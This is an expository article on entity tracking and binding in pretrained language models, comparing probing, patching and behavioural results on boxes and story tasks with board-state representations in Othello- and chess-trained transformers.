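# How pretrained language models bind and track entities, and whether this resembles board-state tracking in game-trained models

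## Binding, tracking and the comparison with games

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general text (pretraining) and may then adapt it to particular uses. They do not build in a component for recording who and what a text describes, but continuing many ordinary texts sensibly requires keeping track of this information. For example, if a character in a story puts a letter in a drawer and later moves it to a coat pocket, a sensible continuation depends on where the letter is now. The ability to keep track of such information is called entity tracking. An entity is any person, object or container that a text introduces and may mention again.

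Researchers have trained small networks with the same general design as language models on nothing but lists of moves in Othello or chess, and found that the current board can be read from the networks' activations. A text about objects and containers resembles a game in that events arrive one at a time and each leaves the world in a definite state. A language model might keep something like a board for the situation in the text and update it sentence by sentence. It might also work in a quite different way, since both methods can produce the same answers.

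### An example with boxes

Much of the work on this question uses a task that Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Their texts describe seven boxes and then report up to twelve events. Three boxes and three events are enough to show the idea:

> The apple is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2, the clock and the jar are in Box 3. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 3. Move the book from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

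A correct continuation names the apple, the watch and the book, in any order. The boxes pass through four conditions on the way:

| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the opening description | apple | book | clock, jar |
| the watch goes in | apple, watch | book | clock, jar |
| the jar comes out | apple, watch | book | clock |
| the book moves | apple, watch, book | empty | clock |

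Each row of the table is a global state, the condition of every entity at one moment. A single cell is a local state, the condition of the queried box. Answering the final question requires only the bottom left cell.

Even if the text had stopped after its opening sentence, a model would still have to keep the apple with Box 1 and the book with Box 2, and a list of the words would not record those pairings. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call this the binding problem in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* It arises whenever a text contains two or more things of the same kind, as when Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The pairings are new in each text, so training cannot have stored them in the network's weights, the numbers that are fixed after training. They have to be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

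Binding is the representation of which attribute (a location, a colour, a set of contents) belongs to which entity. Entity tracking also requires keeping these bindings correct as the text describes changes of state, such as something being put, removed or moved. Researchers have studied how models represent bindings internally far more often than how they handle these changes.

A model can answer some questions about a box's contents by copying from the opening sentence, without tracking any changes. After the watch goes into Box 1, for example, the opening sentence still gives the correct contents of Box 3. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, break down their results by the number of operations that affected the box in question, because copying is enough when that number is zero.

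### The parts of a transformer that matter

The language models and the game models are both transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and moves in a game model. It assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

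Most of the computation inside a layer works on each token separately, and only attention heads carry information from one token's residual stream to another's. At token *i*, a head computes a weight *A*ᵢⱼ for each token *j* up to and including *i*, takes the weighted sum of what it extracts from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. At the final "the" of the boxes text, for instance, a head might attend to "apple" because something marks it as belonging to Box 1, but copy only the fact that the object is an apple.

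Heads in these models attend only backwards, so the network processes the description and the events without access to the question that follows. Later text also never changes the vectors at earlier tokens. The vector at "book" in the opening sentence may encode that the book is in Box 2, and it will still do so after a later sentence moves the book. Computation at later tokens therefore has to override or avoid the outdated binding.

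### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built two sets of probes for the boxes task, each with one probe for each of a hundred possible objects. Each global probe predicts which box holds its object, or that no box does. Each local probe predicts only whether its object is in the queried box. At the end of the example above, correct global probes would place the apple, watch and book in Box 1, the clock in Box 3 and the jar in no box. Correct local probes would predict "yes" for the apple, watch and book and "no" for everything else. Since most of the hundred objects are absent from any given text, a probe that always predicted "absent" would score well. Tang and colleagues also report accuracy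 over the mentioned objects alone.

Success with a simple probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple function can extract. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the boxes' contents from a record of the sentences, so most researchers use linear probes.

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate this with a schematic case. An early stage of a network turns the input into activations *Z*, and a late stage turns *Z* into the output. *Z* has two parts, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. The state of the world can be read from *Z*₁, but the late stage uses only *Z*₂. A probe on *Z*₁ therefore recovers the state perfectly, even though *Z*₁ has no effect on the output.

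Activation patching addresses this gap by changing the model's activations and observing the effect on its answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which other papers call interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. In the boxes example, a researcher writes a second text that differs only in having a pear where the first has an apple, runs the model on it and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the apple text, but replaces the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at "apple" after a certain layer, with those saved from "pear". If the model now names a pear among the contents of Box 1, the activations at that place carried the object's identity to the answer.

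The pair of texts determines what the experiment can find. Changing apple to pear locates the object's identity but reveals little about how the model pairs objects with boxes. To study that, the two texts would have to differ in the pairing. The direction of copying determines whether the experiment tests sufficiency or necessity. If activations from a run with the right answer restore that answer in a run that lacked it, they were sufficient. The original activations were necessary if replacing them with activations from a run with a wrong answer destroys the right one. Neither result implies the other, because when an answer requires two components together, restoring only one will not recover the answer, but damaging either will destroy it.

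Researchers repeat such experiments over many components to assemble a circuit, a set of heads and other parts that together perform most of a task. Path patching, a finer version, changes the signal between two components to test whether one directly affects the other. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a circuit need not be the smallest set that would work. They also warn that other heads sometimes compensate for one that an experiment disables, which makes the disabled head look less important than it was, and that a patching result may not hold for kinds of text the experimenters didn't use.

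Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write a state to and several read from. Editing a single layer may then have little effect, because unedited information still reaches later layers by another route. In an Othello model, for example, predicted moves changed more reliably when researchers edited several layers.

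### Four tests of resemblance

For the comparison with a game model to hold, a language model should meet Li and colleagues' three criteria for a world model. A simple function must recover the state from the activations, the state must not be readily available in the input or output, and changing it must change what the network does. These criteria deliberately leave out the effects of actions, which a comparison with games must also include because games consist of actions. Four tests together cover these requirements.

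One test of the comparison is whether the global state can be read from a language model's activations before any question arrives. A model that predicts legal moves can use the whole board at every turn, whereas a language model can collect the information about Box 1 after the question mentions it. Finding the contents of Box 1 in the activations at the final "the" is weak evidence of a board, because any model about to answer correctly must have them by then. Finding the contents of Boxes 2 and 3 as well, at the full stop before the question, would be much stronger evidence. The information should also be in the activations at a single token, as the board is in the Othello model, because information spread over all the tokens could be little more than the text itself.

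A model must also update the state after each event. Most boxes do not change at any given event, so a high average score can hide a near-total failure to track changes, and this has misled researchers before. Kim and Schuster re-examined a 2021 experiment in which a probe recovered the state of about 75% of entities from two language models, T5 and BART, in texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's final state matched the opening description. In another 24.9%, the beaker ended up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing the history. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases but 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, where the answer depended on following the changes.

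Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the state to produce its output. If it does, editing the activations so that they represent the watch as being in Box 2 should change the answers about Boxes 1 and 2 to match. The state need not determine everything the model writes. Li and colleagues accept a partial influence, provided that its effect on some aspect of the output is predictable. They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a general-purpose system.

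Finally, the state should stay correct in unusual situations. If the text says to remove the jar from Box 1 when the jar is in Box 3, nothing should change. The state should also stay correct when Boxes 1 and 3 each contain a jar and only one is removed, or when a jar is removed and later put back. Tang and colleagues constructed cases of these three kinds because the standard task cannot distinguish taking an object out of one box from striking it off everywhere. Each object in that task occurs only once, so both procedures give the same answers. A board-like state would handle both the ordinary and the unusual cases, while a rule of thumb may handle only the ordinary ones. Game models may also rely on such rules.

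### Available at every token, or updated from the previous state

A natural reading of "keeping track" is that the model holds a state, meets an event, and computes the next state from the two. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write this rule as

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ)

where *q*ₜ is the state after event *t*, *σ*ₜ is the event, and δ is the rule for changing states. In the table above, each row would come from the row before it and one sentence. A recurrent network, an older design that carries one vector forward and rewrites it at every step, fits this rule directly.

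A transformer has no such cell to overwrite. It could imitate one, but at a price. The state that a late layer has computed at one token cannot enter an early layer at the next; a head in a given layer receives only what earlier layers have written. Each step from one state to the next therefore uses up at least one layer, and a text with more events than the network has layers would exhaust it. (Writing the intermediate states out as text avoids the limit, since the written words come back in as new input.)

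A model could get the right state at every token more simply than by updating the previous state. In the boxes example, the last sentence that mentions an object determines where it is. The book was last mentioned in a move to Box 1, the jar in a removal, and the clock in the opening description. A model that looked up the latest mention of each object would have the correct bottom row of the table without using the row above, and it could do the same at every earlier point in the text. The lookups for all the objects could run in parallel in the same few layers. A probe would then find a complete and current global state after each event, even though the model had never computed one state from the previous one.

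The trick works only if the events name the objects they move. In a harder version of the task, Kim and Schuster let a sentence move "the contents" of one box to another, so the last mention of the apple no longer shows where it is. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can still avoid working through the events one by one, because it can combine them before applying them to any state. It merges neighbouring events in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single change, then merges those changes in pairs, and so on. Twelve events take four rounds of merging instead of twelve sequential steps, and in general the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. Some problems need just one layer, such as finding whether a lamp is on after a series of flips of its switch. Attention adds up the flips, and the rest of the layer checks whether the total is odd.

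Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a range of tracking problems and found that ordinary training produced such solutions, though they often failed on sequences unlike those in training, including longer ones. These failures are a reason to test models on the unusual situations, since a parallel method that is exact within the range of its training may still be wrong outside it.

A probe that can read the state after every event therefore does not show whether the model updated the previous state or recomputed the state from the original sentences. Tang and colleagues treat a global state readable at the final token as evidence that a model tracks the world incrementally. Finding such a state would not have settled the question, and failing to find one is more informative. Comparing layers can provide better evidence. If a model works through the changes layer by layer, older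 states should be readable in earlier layers and newer states in later ones. A more direct test is to alter the stored state after one event and check whether the alteration persists through the next few events. It should persist if the model derives each state from the one before, and disappear if the model recomputes the state from the original sentences. The same uncertainty applies to the game models, which may recompute the board from the whole list of moves even when a probe can read it after every move.

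## What game-trained models represent

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, then searched its activations for a representation of the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A transcript lists only the squares played. The mention of a square shows that it is occupied but not the current colour of its disc, which later moves may have flipped several times without naming the square, whereas in the boxes example the latest mention of each object was enough to locate it.

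The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Neither version received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the random-game model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

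They then trained probes to tell, from the residual stream at the latest move, whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer of the random-game model, and 9.4% at best on the championship model. On the untrained network they got about a quarter wrong, so their success depended on what the trained network had computed, and not just on their own capacity to work out a board from a list of moves.

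### Editing the encoded board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this board by editing it. They took an unfinished game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe classified the square as having different contents, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. Changing one square makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the edited board has its own known set of *N* legal moves. They compared this set with the model's *N* most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves in the prediction and the legal moves missing from it. Across 1,000 positions, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

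When the experiment was repeated on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned its replies to these boards one by one from training games, so it must have been applying something more general to the contents of the squares.

These results required edits to five successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after the researchers repeated it in later layers.

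### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour instead of by which player owned them. The rules of Othello are the same for both colours, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When the squares were relabelled as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, the accuracy of linear probes on the random-game model rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Because the players take turns, the direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black before one move and white before the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot follow this alternation.

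When a probe fails to find in a language model a record of the situation in a text, the record may be missing, or the experimenter may have described the situation in terms that the model doesn't use.

The linear code also made the board easier to edit. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues replaced the residual stream *x* at each layer with

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*

where *p* is the probe's direction for "mine" at that square and *α* sets the strength of the push. This single addition reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier step-by-step adjustment. Pushing a square towards "empty", which erases a disc from the encoded board, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

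Later work suggests that the result is not specific to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported that the models learned very similar board features.

### How the board takes shape across layers

A square is empty if nobody has played there, and the model computes this almost at once. From the model's activations, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer and 98.9% after that layer's attention heads, which bring information about earlier moves to the latest token. Some of these heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. The model needs more layers to determine who owns each disc. In *Linear Latent World Models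 in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) measured accuracy across the whole board of 90.8% at the first layer, 98.3% at the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth onwards.

Nanda and colleagues also found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and changing it altered the predicted moves. Still, the model most probably works out the board from the full list of moves at every turn, rather than applying these flips to the previous board. It starts with a rough version and refines it in later layers. Updating the board one move at a time would take a layer for each move, and a game can last 60 moves. Hazineh and colleagues were also able to read the board from an Othello-GPT with a single layer, which could not carry out a chain of updates.

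The model's method of working out the board is less tidy than the final result might suggest. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, traces one rule to a single neuron in the second layer. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that the discs there belong to the player who just moved. The rule takes no account of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. It also does not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

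Othello-GPT seems to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that detected the pattern, or a group of patterns permitting the same move, almost without error. They concluded that the model most likely relies on many independent local rules, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside these rules.

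This objection is serious if a world model has to contain the general rules of the game, but weaker if the question is whether the model represents the board. A board assembled from hundreds of local rules can still be accurate, and the editing experiments show that it affects the predicted moves. Readers of the report also replied that such rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this design can manage. The finished previous board is available only in later layers, so the early layers cannot use it to work out which pieces a move flips. The objection still applies to rare positions, where the local rules may not be enough to correct one another.

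The model can also choose legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board in a growing share of positions. Near the end of a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may suffice. Editing the model's internal board in the second half of games still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the model uses both methods.

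### Chess boards learned from human games

Before the Othello work, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) tested chess-trained transformers using only their predictions. Its notation gives each move as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4. When the prompt is a game followed by only the starting square of the next move, such as f1, the model has to predict a square that the piece on f1 can reach. It can do this reliably only if it has kept track of which piece is there.

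Editing had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games, and Karvonen (2024) suspected that the training data contained too few games. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, he trained two chess models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games written out character by character. At least 99.6% of their moves were legal. Linear probes that classified each square as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of piece reached 99.1% accuracy on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

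In the editing experiment, he picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the transcript unchanged. Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move it. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The smaller model improved from 41.0% to 90.4%. The method was less precise than in Othello. In one example, removing a pawn also made the encoded positions of the other pawns less distinct.

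The two models reached similar accuracy at different depths, the smaller at layer 6 of 8 and the larger only at layer 12 of 16. The computation seems to spread over the depth available, because if the models computed the board in as few layers as possible before choosing a move, both would have finished at about the same layer.

The chess models also encode player skill, which is not part of the board state. Karvonen could tell strong players from weak ones using the models' activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the larger model's activations raised its win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The random moves may have led the model to predict the play of weak players. If so, bad moves in a strange position do not by themselves show that a model has lost track of the pieces. Illegal moves are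 better evidence, though they may also come from a mistake about the rules.

### Comparing whole continuations

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns can hold 1,000 discs and play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

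Their tests therefore compare longer continuations after pairs of openings. If two openings lead to the same board, exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and a model should accept the same ones. If they lead to different boards, the model should accept some continuations after one opening but not the other, and these should match the real differences. Vafa and colleagues treat a continuation as accepted when the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. They applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT:

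| Training data | Same board treated alike | Share of the model's distinctions that are real | Share of real distinctions the model makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| None (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The random-game model gets a near-perfect score, even though it may compute its board using local rules. The championship model fails, but the 1% threshold may be partly responsible. Experts avoid weak moves, so a model trained on their games may give a legal but weak move a probability below 1%, and the test then treats the move as if the model had predicted it to be illegal.

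That defence doesn't explain what happened when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones. With 1% of moves replaced at random, the championship model completed only 66% of games without an illegal move, and with 10% replaced, only 5%. The random-game model completed at least 96% at every rate tested, up to half of all moves. A defender can still attribute the difference to the training data, since the championship model learned from far fewer games and a much narrower range of positions. Earlier probing had also shown its board to be less accurate. But the championship model's legal moves in familiar positions did not reliably predict how it would play in other positions.

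### Searching for failures

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for positions in which chess models fail. They trained 24 12-layer models on random or skilled games, using several training methods. Each test started from the first ten moves of a training game. An attacking program then played legal moves as White. Its strongest version chose moves after which the model gave a high probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model made one illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

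None of the models withstood the attacks. One model, trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in new games, but the strongest attack succeeded against it in 97.2% of trials. A model trained the same way on 16 million Lichess games failed in a little under 40% of trials. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with 60 random legal moves, its failure rate rose to 86.4%, so its apparent reliability had depended partly on the games resembling its training data.

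These figures measure the worst that a determined opponent can do, and a model that tracks the board well but imperfectly would also fail such a test. Against the model trained on ten million random games, the attack produced an illegal move in 44.5% of trials and a false ending in 50.2%. A failure doesn't always mean that the model has the board wrong. Moving a piece that isn't there reveals an error about the board, but the common errors included moving a piece that could not legally move, which might equally come from misapplying the rules on checks or blocked lines.

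Balogh and Jelasity challenge the earlier work more directly. They found that the board read from the last layer had little to do with the model's choice of move. They trained half of their models both to predict moves and to make the board readable from that layer. With the larger datasets, the probes became almost perfectly accurate, but the models were barely harder to defeat. The changes to the activations that would have improved the board reading were almost unrelated to those that would have improved move prediction. In many of the failures, the probe's reading of the board was accurate enough to rule out the illegal move that the model made.

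The choice of layer may explain why the results differ. The last layer's output feeds directly into the next-token prediction, so a model may have finished using its board representation by then. In Karvonen's models, the board was most readable before the final layers, and changing its representation changed the moves. The two sets of results are compatible if the board representation influences the move in the middle of the network and then remains in the residual stream unused.

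### The standard for language models

The game models clearly meet the requirement that the whole state be readable at a single token before any question is asked. They also update the state well, but average accuracy overstates how well. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square still makes about one error for every four Othello boards. Li and colleagues found that probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed than on squares that had stayed the same for a while. In chess, empty squares also inflate the scores. In Balogh and Jelasity's ordinary Lichess model, the probe classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, but only 91.8% of those that held a piece or that it had marked as holding one. Whether the models derive each board from the previous one remains untested, because the Othello edits changed only the latest token and the researchers checked only the next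 move.

The evidence that the represented board state affects the output is strong for the random-game Othello model and reasonably good for Karvonen's chess models, although in neither case does it show that every prediction depends on that state. The models differ most in how well they perform in unusual situations. The random-game Othello model still works with impossible boards and frequent detours, while the championship model breaks down after a few unexpected moves and the chess models fail against a hostile opponent.

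The best game model probably makes occasional errors, relies on local rules and recomputes the situation from the text, so it would be unfair to reject the comparison because a language model does any of these things.

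## Behavioural tests of entity tracking in text

The nearest equivalent of a legal move for a language model is a correct answer about the situation in a text. A model can produce legal moves or correct answers with little or no tracking of the underlying state. Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task after finding that most of a probe's success with the beaker texts came from beakers whose final state was easy to guess.

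### How the boxes test limits guessing

A model might answer a question about a recipe from general knowledge, because eggs often end up in a bowl. General knowledge doesn't help with Kim and Schuster's boxes, since a book is as likely to be in Box 2 as in Box 4. Kim and Schuster also left out instructions that empty a container without naming its contents, as "drain" does in the beaker texts.

A model could also reuse an answer remembered from the training texts, with new names filled in. To prevent this, the researchers made sure that no test text matched a training text in the number of objects each box held at the start. In one version of the test, the training and test texts also shared almost no vocabulary. One set had sentences such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3", and the other had "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C".

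A program generated 2,200 texts. Each text had 91 questions, one about each of the seven boxes after the opening description and after each of the twelve operations. An answer counted as correct only if it named everything in the box and nothing else. As a baseline, Kim and Schuster randomly guessed up to three of the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box, which is much harder to beat than guessing among all the objects in the text.

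A model can give the right answer by copying the opening description if a box is untouched or returns to its original contents, as when a watch goes in and later comes out. Copying fails only when a box's final contents differ from its original ones, so Kim and Schuster reported results for those boxes separately and treated them as the evidence of tracking.

In the follow-up tests reported in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Llama 7B, a 2023 model, answered 97.93% of questions correctly when no operation had affected the box, but only 4.34% when at least one had, which was no better than the guessing baseline. The model showed almost no ability to track changes, although its overall score of 28.67% would have suggested a weak ability.

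### Which models passed in 2023

Kim and Schuster gave each model two worked examples before the test. Flan-T5, a model fine-tuned on many tasks with instructions, repeated the opening description at both sizes tested, 250 million and 3 billion parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion, mostly did the same, but the operations also made it less accurate, even on boxes that still had their original contents.

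Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on the same box, it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the examples used different wording from the test.

Two versions of the task were harder to solve by matching names. One included instructions to move "the contents" of a box. In the other, a text might mention a big brain and a small brain, but call either one "the brain" if it was the only brain in its box. A reader then has to know what the box contains to tell which brain is moving. The model beat the baseline on both versions, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

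Size alone did not explain the result, because GPT-3 was probably about as large as text-davinci-003. Kim and Schuster suspected that the reason was the large amount of code in the GPT-3.5 models' training data.

A much smaller model could also learn the task. After direct training on boxes texts, the base version of T5 was almost perfectly accurate on new ones, while a copy that started from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. When the training texts contained no more than two operations, the pretrained model still answered more than 45% of questions correctly on longer sequences. When the wording changed as well, it did no better than guessing, so what it had learned depended heavily on the form of its training texts.

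### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argued that the boxes task had made entity tracking look rarer than it is, because listing the contents of numbered boxes after a series of commands is more like running a computer program than reading. They therefore wrote templates for short stories and tested both models and people on the stories.

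In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there, and puts the wallet in the box with the pen. The question is where the coin is now. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one location to four objects in four locations.

Each story comes with one of two kinds of test. In an explicit test, the model has to answer a question by writing the location. In an implicit test, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigns to two possible continuations. One might have Mia later pick up the coin from the basket, and the other from the box. They score each continuation *c* as

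*S*(*c*) = Σₖ log *p*(*c*ₖ | story, *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ₋₁)

where *c*ₖ is its *k*th token. The model passes if the continuation consistent with the story gets the higher score. It does not have to understand a question or follow instructions about the form of the answer. People took a matching pair of tests, writing the location in one and choosing between options in the other.

The 48 participants were native English speakers. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, and they saw only the first four levels. After excluding anyone who scored below 50% on a test, Drożdż and Heilbron found average accuracies of 75.3% on the explicit test and 79.3% on the implicit one. Accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the most complex on the explicit test, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the implicit one. Whether the story introduced the object early or late made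 no significant difference.

The main models were Pythia, a 2023 family with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, a later family with four sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion. On the implicit test, Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5%, barely above chance, to 89.6%. Drożdż and Heilbron report that it reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were almost perfect on both tests at every level.

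When the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, or with unlikely ones such as a skyscraper or happiness, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The models were therefore not relying on familiar pairings such as keys and boxes.

### Answering questions and predicting text

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to carry out requests, raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the explicit test by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve accuracy on the implicit test, where the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron concluded that tuning helps a model express what it has tracked but does not make it better at tracking.

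This reading is reasonable, but tuning also changes how a model continues ordinary stories, which could lower its implicit score even if its tracking were unaffected. The large explicit gains are easier to interpret. The original models had high implicit scores before tuning, so they must already have contained much of the necessary information.

The claim about models below one billion parameters therefore depends entirely on the implicit test. On the explicit test, the Pythia models performed at or below chance. The tuned 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 65.6%, below the human average, but its score included a fifth level that people did not attempt. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.5%.

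### How demanding the stories are

In the simplest stories, nothing moves after the object is put somewhere. A correct answer about such a story is not evidence of tracking by the standard Kim and Schuster applied to the boxes task.

Many of the other stories can also be solved by naming the last location mentioned. In the printed examples, this shortcut gives the right answer for five of the seven types of story that people read. If the unprinted stories follow the same templates, it would score about 78% on the mix of stories used, close to the human average. Drożdż and Heilbron controlled for how recently the story had introduced the object, which is different from how recently it had mentioned the object's location. Invented object names do not rule out the shortcut either, because the locations keep their ordinary names.

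The rule fails on most fifth-level stories, so it cannot explain the near-perfect scores of the 70-billion-parameter models. It could explain part of the success of the smallest models that matched people.

The human average is also a questionable benchmark. People got about one in eight of the simplest explicit questions wrong, which suggests that haste or inattention caused some of their errors. They had to answer quickly after reading, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could. The 2026 result shows that large models outperform hurried readers, but it doesn't establish how they compare with careful ones.

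### Accuracy after each update

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used small situations and varied the number of changes from zero to ten. In one task, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, respectively, and pairs of them swap what they hold. In another, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. In a third, people standing in a line change places, and the model is asked whether one person is to the left or right of another.

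Their stateless baseline ignores every update and answers from the initial situation. It is always right when there are no updates, and afterwards right only when the original answer happens to be correct. The table compares it with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, when the researchers did not ask for written reasoning:

| Updates | Swaps: Llama 3 70B | Swaps: baseline | Lights: Llama 3 70B | Lights: baseline |
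|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 35% | 96% | 52% |
| 2 | 58% | 40% | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 38% | 37% | 92% | 53% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 88% | 47% |
| 10 | 24% | 34% | 68% | 44% |

The model answered perfectly after zero swaps and after one, so it could follow the task. From the third swap onwards, it did no better than a system with no information about the swaps. Each figure comes from only 50 texts, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance, but the fall from 100% to 38% is far too large to be explained that way.

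Rezaee and colleagues concluded that even the models that failed on longer sequences generally tracked the changes to some extent. For the swapping task, this conclusion is convincing only for the first two updates.

A model can beat the baseline too easily when the updates leave many answers unchanged. Increasing the number of people in the line from three to five did not make the task harder, probably because more of the questions were about pairs whose order had stayed the same. The researchers therefore tried asking only about pairs whose order had changed. After two swaps among five people, Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 86% on the ordinary questions but only 56% on these, little better than chance, so unchanged pairs had inflated the score in the same way as unchanged boxes.

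Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy after five swaps from 32% to 82%. GPT-4o scored at least 90% on every task at every length, with or without this request. But its replies grew longer as the updates accumulated in both cases. The correlation between reply length and number of updates was 0.91 with the request and 0.85 without it. GPT-4o was probably writing out intermediate steps even when not asked to, in which case its scores are weak evidence of what it can track in its activations alone.

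### Models or tasks

Passing the boxes test seemed to require billions of parameters and training on a great deal of code, whereas the story results suggested that 410 million parameters were enough. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 were probably similar in size, yet only one of them passed the boxes test, so their training must have mattered.

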